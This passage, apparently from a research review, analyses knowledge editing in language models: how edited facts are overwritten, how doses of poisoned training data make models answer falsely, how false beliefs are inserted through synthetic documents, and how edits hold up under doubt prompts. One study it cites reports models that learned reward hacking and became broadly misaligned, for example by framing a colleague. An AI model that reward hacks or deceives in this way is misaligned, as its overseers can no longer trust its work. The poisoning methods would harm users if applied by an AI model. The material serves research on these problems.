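$$\text{CM} = \frac{p_{\theta^m}(k_o) - p_{\theta'}(k_o)}{p_{\theta^m}(k_o)}$$

The weights $\theta^m$ are the model's weights after the first edit and before the second. Li and colleagues used the same method for both edits in a pair. For reverse and composite pairs, the table gives the implicit version of their score, which tests whether the second edit carried over to the fact the first edit changed.

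| Model and method | Single edit (%) | Coverage CS (%) | Coverage CM (%) | Reverse CS (%) | Composite CS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuning | 82.6 | 78.9 | 70.9 | 15.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT2-XL, MEND | 98.4 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 15.3 | 81.4 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 100.0 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 79.2 | 83.9 | 32.3 | 2.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 4.2 | 88.9 |
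| GPT-J, MEND | 100.0 | 95.9 | 82.4 | 6.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0 | 99.8 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 49.3 |

In GPT-J, a second edit displaced the first in at least 95.9% of coverage pairs. The single-edit column is the control, in which the final answer was written directly into the original model. Comparing the first two columns shows how much an earlier edit interferes with a later one. With MEND, the earlier edit lowered the later one's success by 7.4 points in GPT2-XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. With ROME, it made almost no difference. With MEMIT in GPT2-XL, the later edit succeeded more often than the single edit did, perhaps because the answer inserted first was easier to displace than the original one.

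These results show that one edit can overwrite another, but not how strongly the first one resisted. An editing method typically keeps adjusting its target until the new answer is likely, so even a single edit is strong. Weaker edits might reveal differences that disappear when every score is close to 100%. When the same method makes both edits, the result also depends on both how durable the first edit is and how strong the second is. Inserting facts with each method and then trying to overwrite them all with one fixed method would separate the two.

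MEMIT's results for GPT2-XL show that the two measures can diverge. The later answer won in 83.9% of pairs, but the average Conflict Magnitude was only 32.3%. One reason may be that the first answer often kept much of its probability even when it became less likely than the later one. Weak first edits can also distort the average, as they do for $R$. If an edit raises an answer's probability only to 0.01 and the next edit raises that same probability to 0.03, the magnitude for that pair is −200%, which offsets the full removal of the old answer in two other pairs.

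The low scores for reverse pairs should not count as resistance. ROME uses the subject of a sentence as its key, so an edit about Jacques changes what the model retrieves for Jacques but not for Marie. The Conflict Magnitude for ROME and MEMIT on these pairs was within two points of zero. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the second fact removed 97.2% of the first fact's probability, but the replacement was the more likely answer in only 4.2% of pairs, so fine-tuning weakened the old association without establishing the new one in the same direction. Developers who correct a fact should therefore test it in the direction users will ask about it.

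In composite pairs, the second edit often also damaged the fact connecting the two edits, such as that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. The probability of that fact fell by 25% to 89% in GPT2-XL and by 43% to 90% in GPT-J, depending on the method.

### Changing the same fact three times

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the same 1,000 facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, using questions from zsRE. The first round inserted the correct answers, the second replaced them with plausible false ones, and the third restored the correct answers.

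The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions instead of asking it to produce an answer. The options included the model's original answer and the answer the latest edit was meant to teach, and one version of the test added an "uncertain" option. The score was the share of questions on which the model picked the latest edit's answer.

| Editor | Round 1: correct answers (%) | Round 2: false answers (%) | Round 3: correct answers again (%) |
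|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The unedited model chose the correct answers 33.7% of the time. AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4% in round one to 56.6% in round two, where the target is the conflicting answer. The 56.6% is therefore the success rate of the overwriting, not the share of first-round facts that survived. The other 43.4% of choices don't measure survival either, because the round-two options, as Gu and colleagues define them, do not include the first-round answer. A model that would still produce that answer has to choose something else.

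Resistance from the first edit is one possible reason for the lower success in round two. Another is that the targets had changed from true answers to false ones, and false answers may be harder to write into any model. Inserting the false answers directly into the unedited model would have shown how much of the drop came from the change in targets.

The third round can be compared more directly with the first because both use the same targets. AlphaEdit scored 45.7 points above the unedited model after the first round, but only 23.1 points above it after the third. UltraEdit came closer to its first-round score, but it had scored only 3.6 points above the unedited model in that round, so it had little gain to lose.

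Gu and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to lasting traces that conflicts leave in the weights, but the number of edits could also be responsible. The model had received 3,000 edits by the end of round three, and their benchmark tests confirm that AlphaEdit harms a model as edits accumulate. A control would replace the second round with 1,000 edits to other facts, then reinsert the correct answers as in round three. If the score were still about 57%, contradiction would not be the cause.

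The study also gives a reason to test displacement in more than one format. After one round, the model edited with UltraEdit gave the exact target answer to 58.5% of direct questions but picked it in only 37.3% of multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues call this pattern surface compliance and take it as evidence that the edit left the underlying memory unchanged. It could also mean that the edit works for direct questions but doesn't carry over to multiple choice. Either way, the crossover dose could depend heavily on the question format.

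### Damage to facts that nobody contradicted

A conflict attack can also harm facts unrelated to the contradiction. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones. In one set of experiments they stopped there, and in another they also trained the models on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new facts. In both, they tested how well the models retained the first 2,000 facts, which none of the later training contradicted.

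They also varied which neurons could change, to see whether putting new information in certain neurons would do less harm. They had added up the gradients at each neuron during earlier training, and they counted neurons with small totals as rarely used and those with large totals as heavily used.

New facts that contradicted nothing did little damage. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the first 2,000 facts was about 93% after ordinary fine-tuning and above 98% when only rarely used neurons could change. Contradictory facts had a very different effect:

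| Neurons that could change | Unrelated facts kept after 10 contradictions (%) | Contradictions learned (%) | Unrelated facts kept after 1,000 contradictions (%) | Contradictions learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 99.1 |
| 8,000 rarely used | 90.9 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 20,000 rarely used | 73.5 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 99.6 |
| 20,000 heavily used | 44.9 | 100.0 | 18.5 | 99.2 |
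| 20,000 random | 68.8 | 94.4 | 23.5 | 99.5 |

With 1,000 contradictions, accuracy on the unrelated facts fell to between 8% and 24% whichever neurons the researchers trained. With ten contradictions, the choice of neurons made a large difference. Training 8,000 rarely used neurons protected the old facts mainly because the model hardly learned the new answers. When the researchers trained 20,000 random neurons instead, the model learned 94% of the contradictions and kept 69% of the unrelated facts. The larger GPT2-XL and GPT-J models also lost unrelated facts when trained on contradictions.

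The 93% and 18% results for ordinary fine-tuning came after different amounts of training. Full fine-tuning continued until the model had learned the new facts, which took twice as many passes through the data when they were contradictory. The contradictory training was also a third stage, so the model had received more training since learning the first 2,000 facts when it was tested on them. The LoRA runs address the first problem by using the same settings for both kinds of facts. In those runs, the contradictory facts again did far more damage, even though the model learned them less well.

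However, ten contradictions did at least as much damage as 1,000 in ordinary fine-tuning, which is harder to explain if contradiction is the cause. If each contradiction did its own damage, 1,000 should have been much worse. Training repeatedly on only ten sentences may damage a small model whatever the sentences say. Clemente and colleagues tried smaller sets only with contradictory facts, so there is no run on ten non-contradictory facts to test this.

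In addition, the researchers had taught the model the unrelated facts by fine-tuning it just beforehand, and facts added after pretraining tend to be easier to lose than facts learned during it. The results are therefore better evidence about how a contradiction affects other inserted facts than about how it affects a model's knowledge in general.

If London examples erase inserted facts in general, the conflict-specific loss for Paris will be large even if the contradiction did nothing particular to Paris. A remedy is to insert a second group of facts that the later training never contradicts, and to score both groups in the same conflict run. Suppose retention is 0.90 for both groups in the neutral control, but in the conflict run it is 0.10 for the contradicted facts and 0.20 for the others. The conflict-specific loss is 0.80, but the uncontradicted facts also lost 0.70, so only 0.10 is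 specific to the contradicted facts.

### Doses for common and rare facts

The best dose measurements come from research on data poisoning. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) measured how many false training samples it takes to make a model answer wrongly about well-known and obscure topics. They chose ten pairs, each matching a well-known topic with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. The targeted facts came from pretraining, so the experiment corresponds to the run on an original model with no inserted fact.

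Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 200 false samples raised its error rate by 34.9 percentage points on the well-known topics and 53.6 points on the obscure ones. The obscure topics took about 40% fewer samples to reach the same error rate.

Peng and colleagues subtract the error rate before the poisoning, so the model's earlier mistakes are not counted as losses. But this does not adjust for how many correct answers the model had to lose, and a model usually knows less about obscure topics. If it had started with hypothetical accuracies of 90% on the well-known topics and 70% on the obscure ones, it would have lost 39% of what it knew about the well-known topics and 77% of what it knew about the obscure ones. That gap is wider than the gap in percentage points.

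The error rate also isn't a crossover dose, because it counts every wrong answer, whether or not it is the planted one. A model that has become confused about a founding date counts the same as one that confidently repeats the planted date. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would show whether the planted answer had replaced the original or the original had only weakened.

The number of false samples mattered more than their share of the data would suggest. Diluting them with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary text reduced the errors, but the difference between obscure and well-known topics remained. To compare studies, readers therefore need the number of false samples as well as their percentage of the training data.

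Smaller models were also easier to mislead. At 200 samples, the increase in errors was 37% larger in small models than in large ones on well-known topics, and 64% larger on obscure topics. Models that their developers had compressed, by removing parts of a larger model and retraining the rest, were easier to mislead than the originals. Peng and colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation. A fact that appears often in pretraining may be stored in many places, so changing some of them leaves others intact. The size and compression results fit this account, but the models also differ in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism.

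General ability hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 67.6% after 200 training samples on well-known topics. Some damage spread to related topics. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15. The reported ratio between related and unrelated topics implies that errors on unrelated topics rose by only about 4 points.

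The effects of contradictory training spread far less here than in the GPT-2 experiments. The models were larger, LoRA limited how the weights could change, and the false statements in each run concerned a narrow topic instead of 1,000 separate facts. The tests also drew on pretrained knowledge, while Clemente and colleagues tested facts they had recently added. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and running both tests on one model would help show which does. Until then, the claim that contradictions destroy unrelated knowledge holds for small models with recently added facts and shouldn't be extended to language models in general.

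We don't yet know whether inserted facts behave like rare ones. An edit written from a single sentence has had little of the repetition that might protect a well-known fact, which suggests that a small dose of conflicting data would overwrite the edit. But editing methods often push the probability of the new answer above 99%, higher than for many pretrained facts. Measuring the same dose curve for an edited fact, an obscure fact and a well-known one would answer the question.

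### Does resistance block legitimate correction?

The main argument against making inserted facts as resistant as possible is that it also makes them harder to correct. True and false training examples in the same form produce the same kind of gradient, so if an edit is built so that 200 false examples can't displace it, 200 true ones can't either. Facts about who holds an office or which treatment a guideline recommends will change, and updating them would be harder, as would fixing a mistake in the original edit.

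Developers usually have tools that poisoners lack, which counts against this worry. A poisoner who can only add text to a training set controls a small part of the data and doesn't choose the training settings. A developer can edit the weights directly, repeat the correction as often as needed, or return to a copy of the model saved before the edit. The coverage results from Li and colleagues suggest that a second edit is usually enough to replace the inserted fact. So an insertion could in principle be hard to displace with training data but easy to replace by editing the weights. Developers lose this advantage when anyone can download the weights, because an attacker can then use the same editing method.

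None of the methods in those tests was designed to resist contradiction, so the results show that current edits don't block correction, but not whether a hardened edit would. A study of a hardened edit should therefore report two crossover doses, one for contradictory training data and one for the tool the developer would use to make corrections. Ideally, the first dose is much larger than the second.

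Correcting an edited fact can also make other correct answers less likely, which a simple success rate doesn't show. Li and colleagues tested reversals on questions with several correct answers, such as where a person studied, by changing one correct answer to something else and then back again. In GPT-J, ROME restored the chosen answer more than 99% of the time, but 67% of the other correct answers were less likely than in the original model. This rose to 79% when the answers had little in common. Writing several correct answers together with MEMIT reduced the share to between 2% and 4%, partly because the method trains on some of the answers that the test then checks. It also restored the chosen answer less often, in 94% and 80% of cases. For a developer who wants to undo an edit completely, restoring a saved copy of the earlier model is safer than making a second edit.

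Researchers disagree about what should happen to the old answer. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoME* that old and new answers coexist after an ordinary edit and interfere with each other. Their method calculates the change that would teach the old answer, removes the part it shares with the change for the new answer, and subtracts a portion of the rest while adding the new answer. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, this raised MEMIT's overall score from 85.8 to 86.4, but in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the score stayed at 78.2. Removing the old answer might also make it harder for training on outdated articles to reverse an update, but the researchers didn't test the edits after further training.

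Clemente and colleagues instead recommend keeping both answers and attaching a context to each, though they did not test this approach. People who learn that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet still remember that it used to be. In a model, the relation could include a date, so that (company, chief executive in 2024) and (company, chief executive in 2026) lead to different names. The two associations would then not conflict by the definition used here, so a developer could add the second without removing the first. But much of the difficulty would remain because users mostly ask undated questions, and the model still has to give one name first.

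They also tested whether a developer could spot contradictions before training on them. A simple classifier used a model's output probabilities to sort statements into familiar, new and contradictory ones. It was 98.3% accurate for a pretrained GPT-2, compared with 33% for guessing. The statements were short and the new ones were about invented people and places, so real documents would be harder to sort. The classifier detects only that a statement disagrees with the model, so somebody still has to check which is right. Holding back contradictory examples until then could protect an inserted fact without making it harder to edit.

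## Conflicting claims in the prompt

Training a model on a conflicting answer changes its weights, so it affects every later conversation. A user can also contradict an inserted fact in the prompt, for example by writing that the Space Needle is not in Paris. This leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Such a prompt tests whether the model's answer follows the prompt or the association in its weights.

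A fact can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the invented example of Paris and London, ten training examples for London left "Paris" well ahead. The same model might still answer Seattle if a user wrote "Are you sure? Every guidebook says Seattle", because chat models learn to use what the user tells them. Conversely, a model that learned about the Paris location from thousands of synthetic documents might answer every objection with details from those documents, yet switch to London after 80 training examples. Each example directly lowers the probability of "Paris", however well the model can defend that answer.

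In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put a notice at the top of every synthetic training document saying that its content was false. When they showed the model such a document in a prompt and asked about it, the model easily recognised it as untrustworthy. Yet training on these documents inserted the false facts about as well as training without the notice, except for the most absurd ones.

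### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether an inserted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth and divide it into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model sticks to the fact when challenged. The third part is whether the model's internal representation of the fact resembles those of facts learned in pretraining.

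Researchers inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by how plausible they were before insertion. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its pretraining data end.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
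| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The experiment compared three ways of inserting each fact. For synthetic-document fine-tuning, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that argued for the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

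One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether it generalized, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and synthetic documents both carried the false facts into tasks like these. AlphaEdit mostly did not, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it was built for short associations such as (Space Needle, city) → Paris. Each false fact came as a story of several paragraphs, which the researchers had to break into one-sentence edits. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help.

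The robustness tests started from open questions about the fact and then added one of three kinds of pressure:

- **Adversarial system prompt:** an instruction told the model that its recent fine-tuning had taught it something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- **Self-critique:** the model had to find what was false in a text that took the inserted fact for granted.
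- **Debate:** over four turns, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions and argued against the fact.

The adversarial system prompt lowered belief only slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents, but substantially in the prompted models. In the critique test, the document-trained models usually failed to identify the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible. In the debates, they kept defending most of their inserted facts, often with details from the invented stories, whereas the prompted models often gave theirs up. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit also held up poorly, but belief in them was so low to begin with that these tests are weak evidence of how well a successful edit would hold.

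Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers inserted six facts into Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and had it question its own knowledge in up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Its belief in the facts did not fall consistently, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Egregious facts held up much less well, and the result could depend on the test. The model with the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, how likely the original model was to give the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most belief scores. Studies that compare insertion methods should therefore use the same facts for each method.

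The scoring could also miss some loss of the inserted fact. A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Suppose a model gives 80 answers for the false fact and 20 for the true one, but when the prompt disputes the false fact, it gives 40 and 10 and hedges in the other 50. The score is 80% both times, although the model asserts the false fact half as often in the second case. Reporting the share of ambiguous answers in each condition would reveal the drop.

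The researchers examined how the model represents facts internally by training probes, simple classifiers that use its activations to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most facts inserted by prompting or documents as true, and the original facts as false. The prompted facts passed this test even though the model abandoned them under pressure. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true inserted facts, learned to recognise the false ones. It detected most of them but missed all the document-trained facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Detecting a fact this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text.

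### Doubt prompts for edited models

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler test for edited models, which uses two doubt prompts. One only questions the new answer, and the other rejects it and suggests the old one. An edit passes if the new answer appears anywhere in the model's output. The table gives results for CounterFact edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It includes SERAC, which keeps edits in an external memory, and IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt.

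| Method | Direct prompt (%) | Fill-in-the-blank (%) | Doubt prompt (%) | Old answer appears under doubt (%) | R under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 55.6 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 30.6 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 66.7 | 16.9 | 40.7 | 0.16 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 73.4 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 0.23 |
| SERAC | 100.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 40.8 | 0.08 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 97.8 | 1.3 | 49.3 | 0.00 |

The last column uses the normalised retention formula, with the score under doubt replacing the score after further training. The floor is 1.1%, the rate at which the unedited model gave the new answers to direct prompts. A matched floor would require testing the unedited model on the doubt prompts as well.

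The fill-in-the-blank prompts serve as a partial neutral control because they change the wording without contradicting anything. SERAC fails almost all of them, so its low score under doubt may have little to do with doubt. IKE passes nearly all of them but fails almost all the prompts that add an objection. ROME's and MEMIT's scores drop somewhat with the new wording and much more under doubt. Both methods do better in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, where 44.8% of ROME's edits and 58.7% of MEMIT's pass under doubt.

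Searching the output for keywords is a crude way to score these conversations. If the inserted answer is Paris and the old one is Seattle, the reply "It is in Seattle, not Paris" passes because it contains "Paris". It also counts as a return to the old answer because it contains "Seattle", but if the user has just suggested Seattle, the model may only be repeating it.

Results also depend on which doubt prompt a study uses. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports two doubt scores separately for 120 CounterFact edits. With ROME, Llama 2 scored 3% on the first and 41% on the second, while GPT2-XL scored 36% and 7%, so the order of the two models reverses from one score to the other.

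The paper's own method, MEGA, scored 100% and 97% in Llama 2. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations whenever a detector identifies a question about an edited fact. Such an edit can withstand almost all objections, but these scores don't show whether it would survive further training, which could change the activations that the adjustment was designed for.

### Facts supplied through a trained prompt format

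Synthetic-document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that treats any fact inside a special tag in its system prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts, placing each document's fact in the tag before the document. They trained a second version further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag.

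They then used the tag for facts the model had not trained on, and the user pushed back twice, first saying that reliable sources contradicted the fact and then claiming to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. Across 80 facts with four conversations each, the original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, the trained model 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning 55%. Models trained on synthetic documents about one particular fact resisted pushback better than either version.

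A conversation counts as held only if the model asserted the fact at the start and after both rebuttals, so these percentages don't distinguish facts that the model never accepted from facts that it gave up. If the model had asserted the fact at the start in 60% of conversations, a final 47% would mean that about 78% of those initial assertions survived. Reporting the initial percentage alongside the final one would separate the two kinds of failure.

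### Agreeable models and rigid edits

When a prompt disputes an inserted fact, a model may drop the fact because training has made it agreeable rather than because the insertion was shallow. The same challenge might also make it abandon facts from pretraining. A control would dispute pretrained facts in the same words, for example by claiming that references place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris. If the model gave up 70% of the pretrained facts and 75% of the inserted ones, only 5 percentage points of the loss would be specific to the insertion.

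A model's tendency to agree with the user can't explain every reversal. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user who chatted with a MEMIT-edited model about topics related to the edited fact, without telling it the answer. In 38% of 50 conversations, the model gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer without settling on either one.

Most of these tests also insert falsehoods, so the objection is correct and the model's other knowledge supports it. A developer who inserts a true update, such as the name of a new chief executive, needs to know how the model responds to a false objection. An agreeable model would accept the objection in both cases, while a model that checks claims against its other knowledge might resist the false objection better.

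Persistence can also be misleading. An edit that ties "Paris" closely to the words "Space Needle" may produce that answer whatever else the prompt contains. In one example from Sutradhar and Roger, the tag held a false founding date for Netflix, and the model responded to both rebuttals by repeating that the statement was accurate. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened that habit without changing what the model treats as true, and the researchers warn that this training makes their belief scores harder to trust. A follow-up question can help detect the problem. If a model keeps answering "Paris" but names Puget Sound as the nearest water, it isn't using the first answer to work out the second.

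Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong" as signs of doubt. In the version with reinforcement learning, facts with more of these terms survived pushback less often (a rank correlation of −0.37). They found no such relation in the version without it, so this method can't yet replace questioning the model.

### From prompt tests to later training

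Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, can become misaligned in other ways, for example by framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this broader misalignment by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The belief passed the prompt tests but failed to control what the model learned next. In those tests, the trained model expressed the belief far more often than the original model, including under adversarial prompts and in debate.

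Reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests then taught the model to hack. On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, the four runs that started from the document-trained model scored 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. An exact test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with four runs against five. Stating in the system prompt during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment, although training the model on documents with the same idea did not.

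Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not override an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. In a comparison experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead the model to show those views after it learned to hack. However, both experiments concern a judgement about what is acceptable, and the results might differ for a fact like the location of the Space Needle.

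This study comes close to measuring both kinds of resistance on one belief, but it doesn't show how they are related. The reinforcement learning rewarded hacking and never taught that hacking was unacceptable, so it was not a conflict attack. The misalignment score measures how the belief affected later learning, not how much of the belief remained. The robustness tests by Slocum and colleagues and the doubt prompts by Ma and colleagues apply pressure only in the prompt, while the ConflictEdit and data-poisoning experiments apply it to the weights.

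A prompt test can show how a model will respond to users who disagree with it, and whether it can still produce the old answer. It can't show how many contradictory examples it would take to displace the new one. There is some reason to doubt that deeper beliefs last longer. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made inserted facts generalize much better, but O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching a fact through varied examples did not help it survive training on later facts.

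Researchers could compare the prompt and training tests directly on copies of one edited model. For each fact, they would record how often the model keeps the new answer when prompted with a fixed set of objections, then train a copy on a rival answer and count the examples needed before the model prefers it. If the answers the model kept more often also took more examples to displace, a prompt test could replace some of the training runs and save compute. The facts compared would need similar probabilities in the original model, because an answer that was already plausible might do well on both tests however it was inserted.

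## Whether a lost fact is erased or only out of reach

Suppose an editor inserts (Space Needle, city) → Paris, and after further training the model answers London. This wrong answer could have three explanations. The association with Paris may be gone from the weights. The association may still be there, but the model no longer uses it when answering. Or the model may retrieve both Paris and London and rank London higher. The same three possibilities apply to the original answer, Seattle, after an edit replaces it.

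Each explanation would need different evidence:

- **Erased:** the model does no better on Paris than a copy that had the same later training but never learned Paris. This has to hold for every method of looking, as long as the method doesn't supply the answer itself.
- **Present but unused:** "Paris" is very unlikely in ordinary answers, but a change that contains no information about Paris, such as switching off part of a layer, brings it back.
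- **Competing:** both answers have a noticeable probability, or the model accepts both as correct, and weakening one strengthens the other.

Erasure is the hardest to establish because a search can miss a stored fact by using the wrong method. The other two possibilities, that the answer is outranked by another or that it is stored but unused, overlap because an answer that is always outranked is never used. Most experiments so far have looked for the pretrained answer after an edit, and fewer have looked for an inserted answer after later training.

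### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite the old answer or only suppress it. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix $\hat{W}$, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

$$W_{\text{masked}} = \hat{W} \odot K$$

The weight keeps its edited value where the mask $K$ is 1 and becomes zero where $K$ is 0, rather than returning to its value before the edit.

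To find the ROME mask for each model, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations, each producing an edited matrix. They applied the same mask to all of them and trained only the mask. Its entries ranged between 0 and 1 during training, and a threshold then turned them into zeros and ones. The training objective kept the model's output close to the unedited model's. It also penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the weights, or that failed to make the old answer about 20 times as likely as the new one.

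They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they trained the mask on one batch of 1,000 edits, tested it on another, and masked only the last edited layer. The table shows how often the masked model ranked the old answer above the new one. The last column shows the share of unseen edits for which the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer (%) | Old answer preferred, training edits (%) | Old answer preferred, unseen edits (%) | Same first choice, unseen edits (%) |
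|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

The edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases without the mask. With the mask, they preferred it for over 80% of the training edits and roughly 70% or more of the unseen ones. The mask's training didn't include the old answers for the unseen edits, so that information must come from the weights that remain. This is good evidence that these methods seldom erase the old answer, which is not very surprising for ROME because it changes only one matrix.

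The mask also reversed edits it was not trained on, which suggests that different edits depend on a shared mechanism rather than each on its own set of weights. Holmov and colleagues propose that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal for the new answer, which attention in later layers then amplifies. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer rose from 0.13 to 4.55 after a ROME edit. The mask removed most of the extra attention, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they did in the original model. Each edit must still store something specific, since it has to specify its own new answer.

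Several controls support this account:

- **Unseen relations:** on ten relations absent from training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.
- **General damage:** perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and fell to 25.7 with the mask. In Llama 3.2 with MEMIT, however, the mask raised it from 10.8 to 12.5.
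- **A simpler rule:** zeroing the weights that the edit had changed most also reversed over 90% of edits, but only after removing 30% of the weights.
- **Editing with the mask in place:** the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%. The paper concludes that the shared mechanism is necessary, although more than a third of the edits still worked.

The study doesn't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from simply disrupting the layer. A badly damaged model would give the old answer the higher probability about half the time by chance, so 59% is weak evidence. The last column of the table is more convincing, because chance would rarely reproduce the unedited model's top prediction. But that prediction may not be the correct fact, since the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%.

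Setting weights to zero also makes the result harder to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, the edit's changes were only about a tenth as large at the masked positions as across the whole matrix, so most of what the mask removes there is original weight. The mask may therefore counteract the edit's signal rather than remove the edit. A better test would restore the pre-edit values at the same positions. If the old answer returned just as often, the edit's changes at those positions would be responsible for its loss.

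### Prompts that bring back the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. The paper used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that suggests it. For example, after an edit changed the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the opening "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Joe Biden" again.

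The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the old answer on cases adapted from CounterFact.

| Method | Wikipedia summary (%) | Repetition (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates don't show how common superficial edits are, because the researchers built the test set from cases that had already shown the effect. They are more useful for comparing types of prompts. For instance, AlphaEdit's edits were twice as likely to fail after a Wikipedia summary as after a question.

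To find the components responsible, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the opening text, then copied internal states from one run into the other. They found effects in two places. In the earlier layers, at the last token of the subject's name, the opening text suppressed the new answer without the old answer overtaking it. The old answer overtook the new one in the later layers, at the position where the model predicts its next word. Some of the attention heads in these later layers (the separate units within each layer's attention part) were adding information about the old answer.

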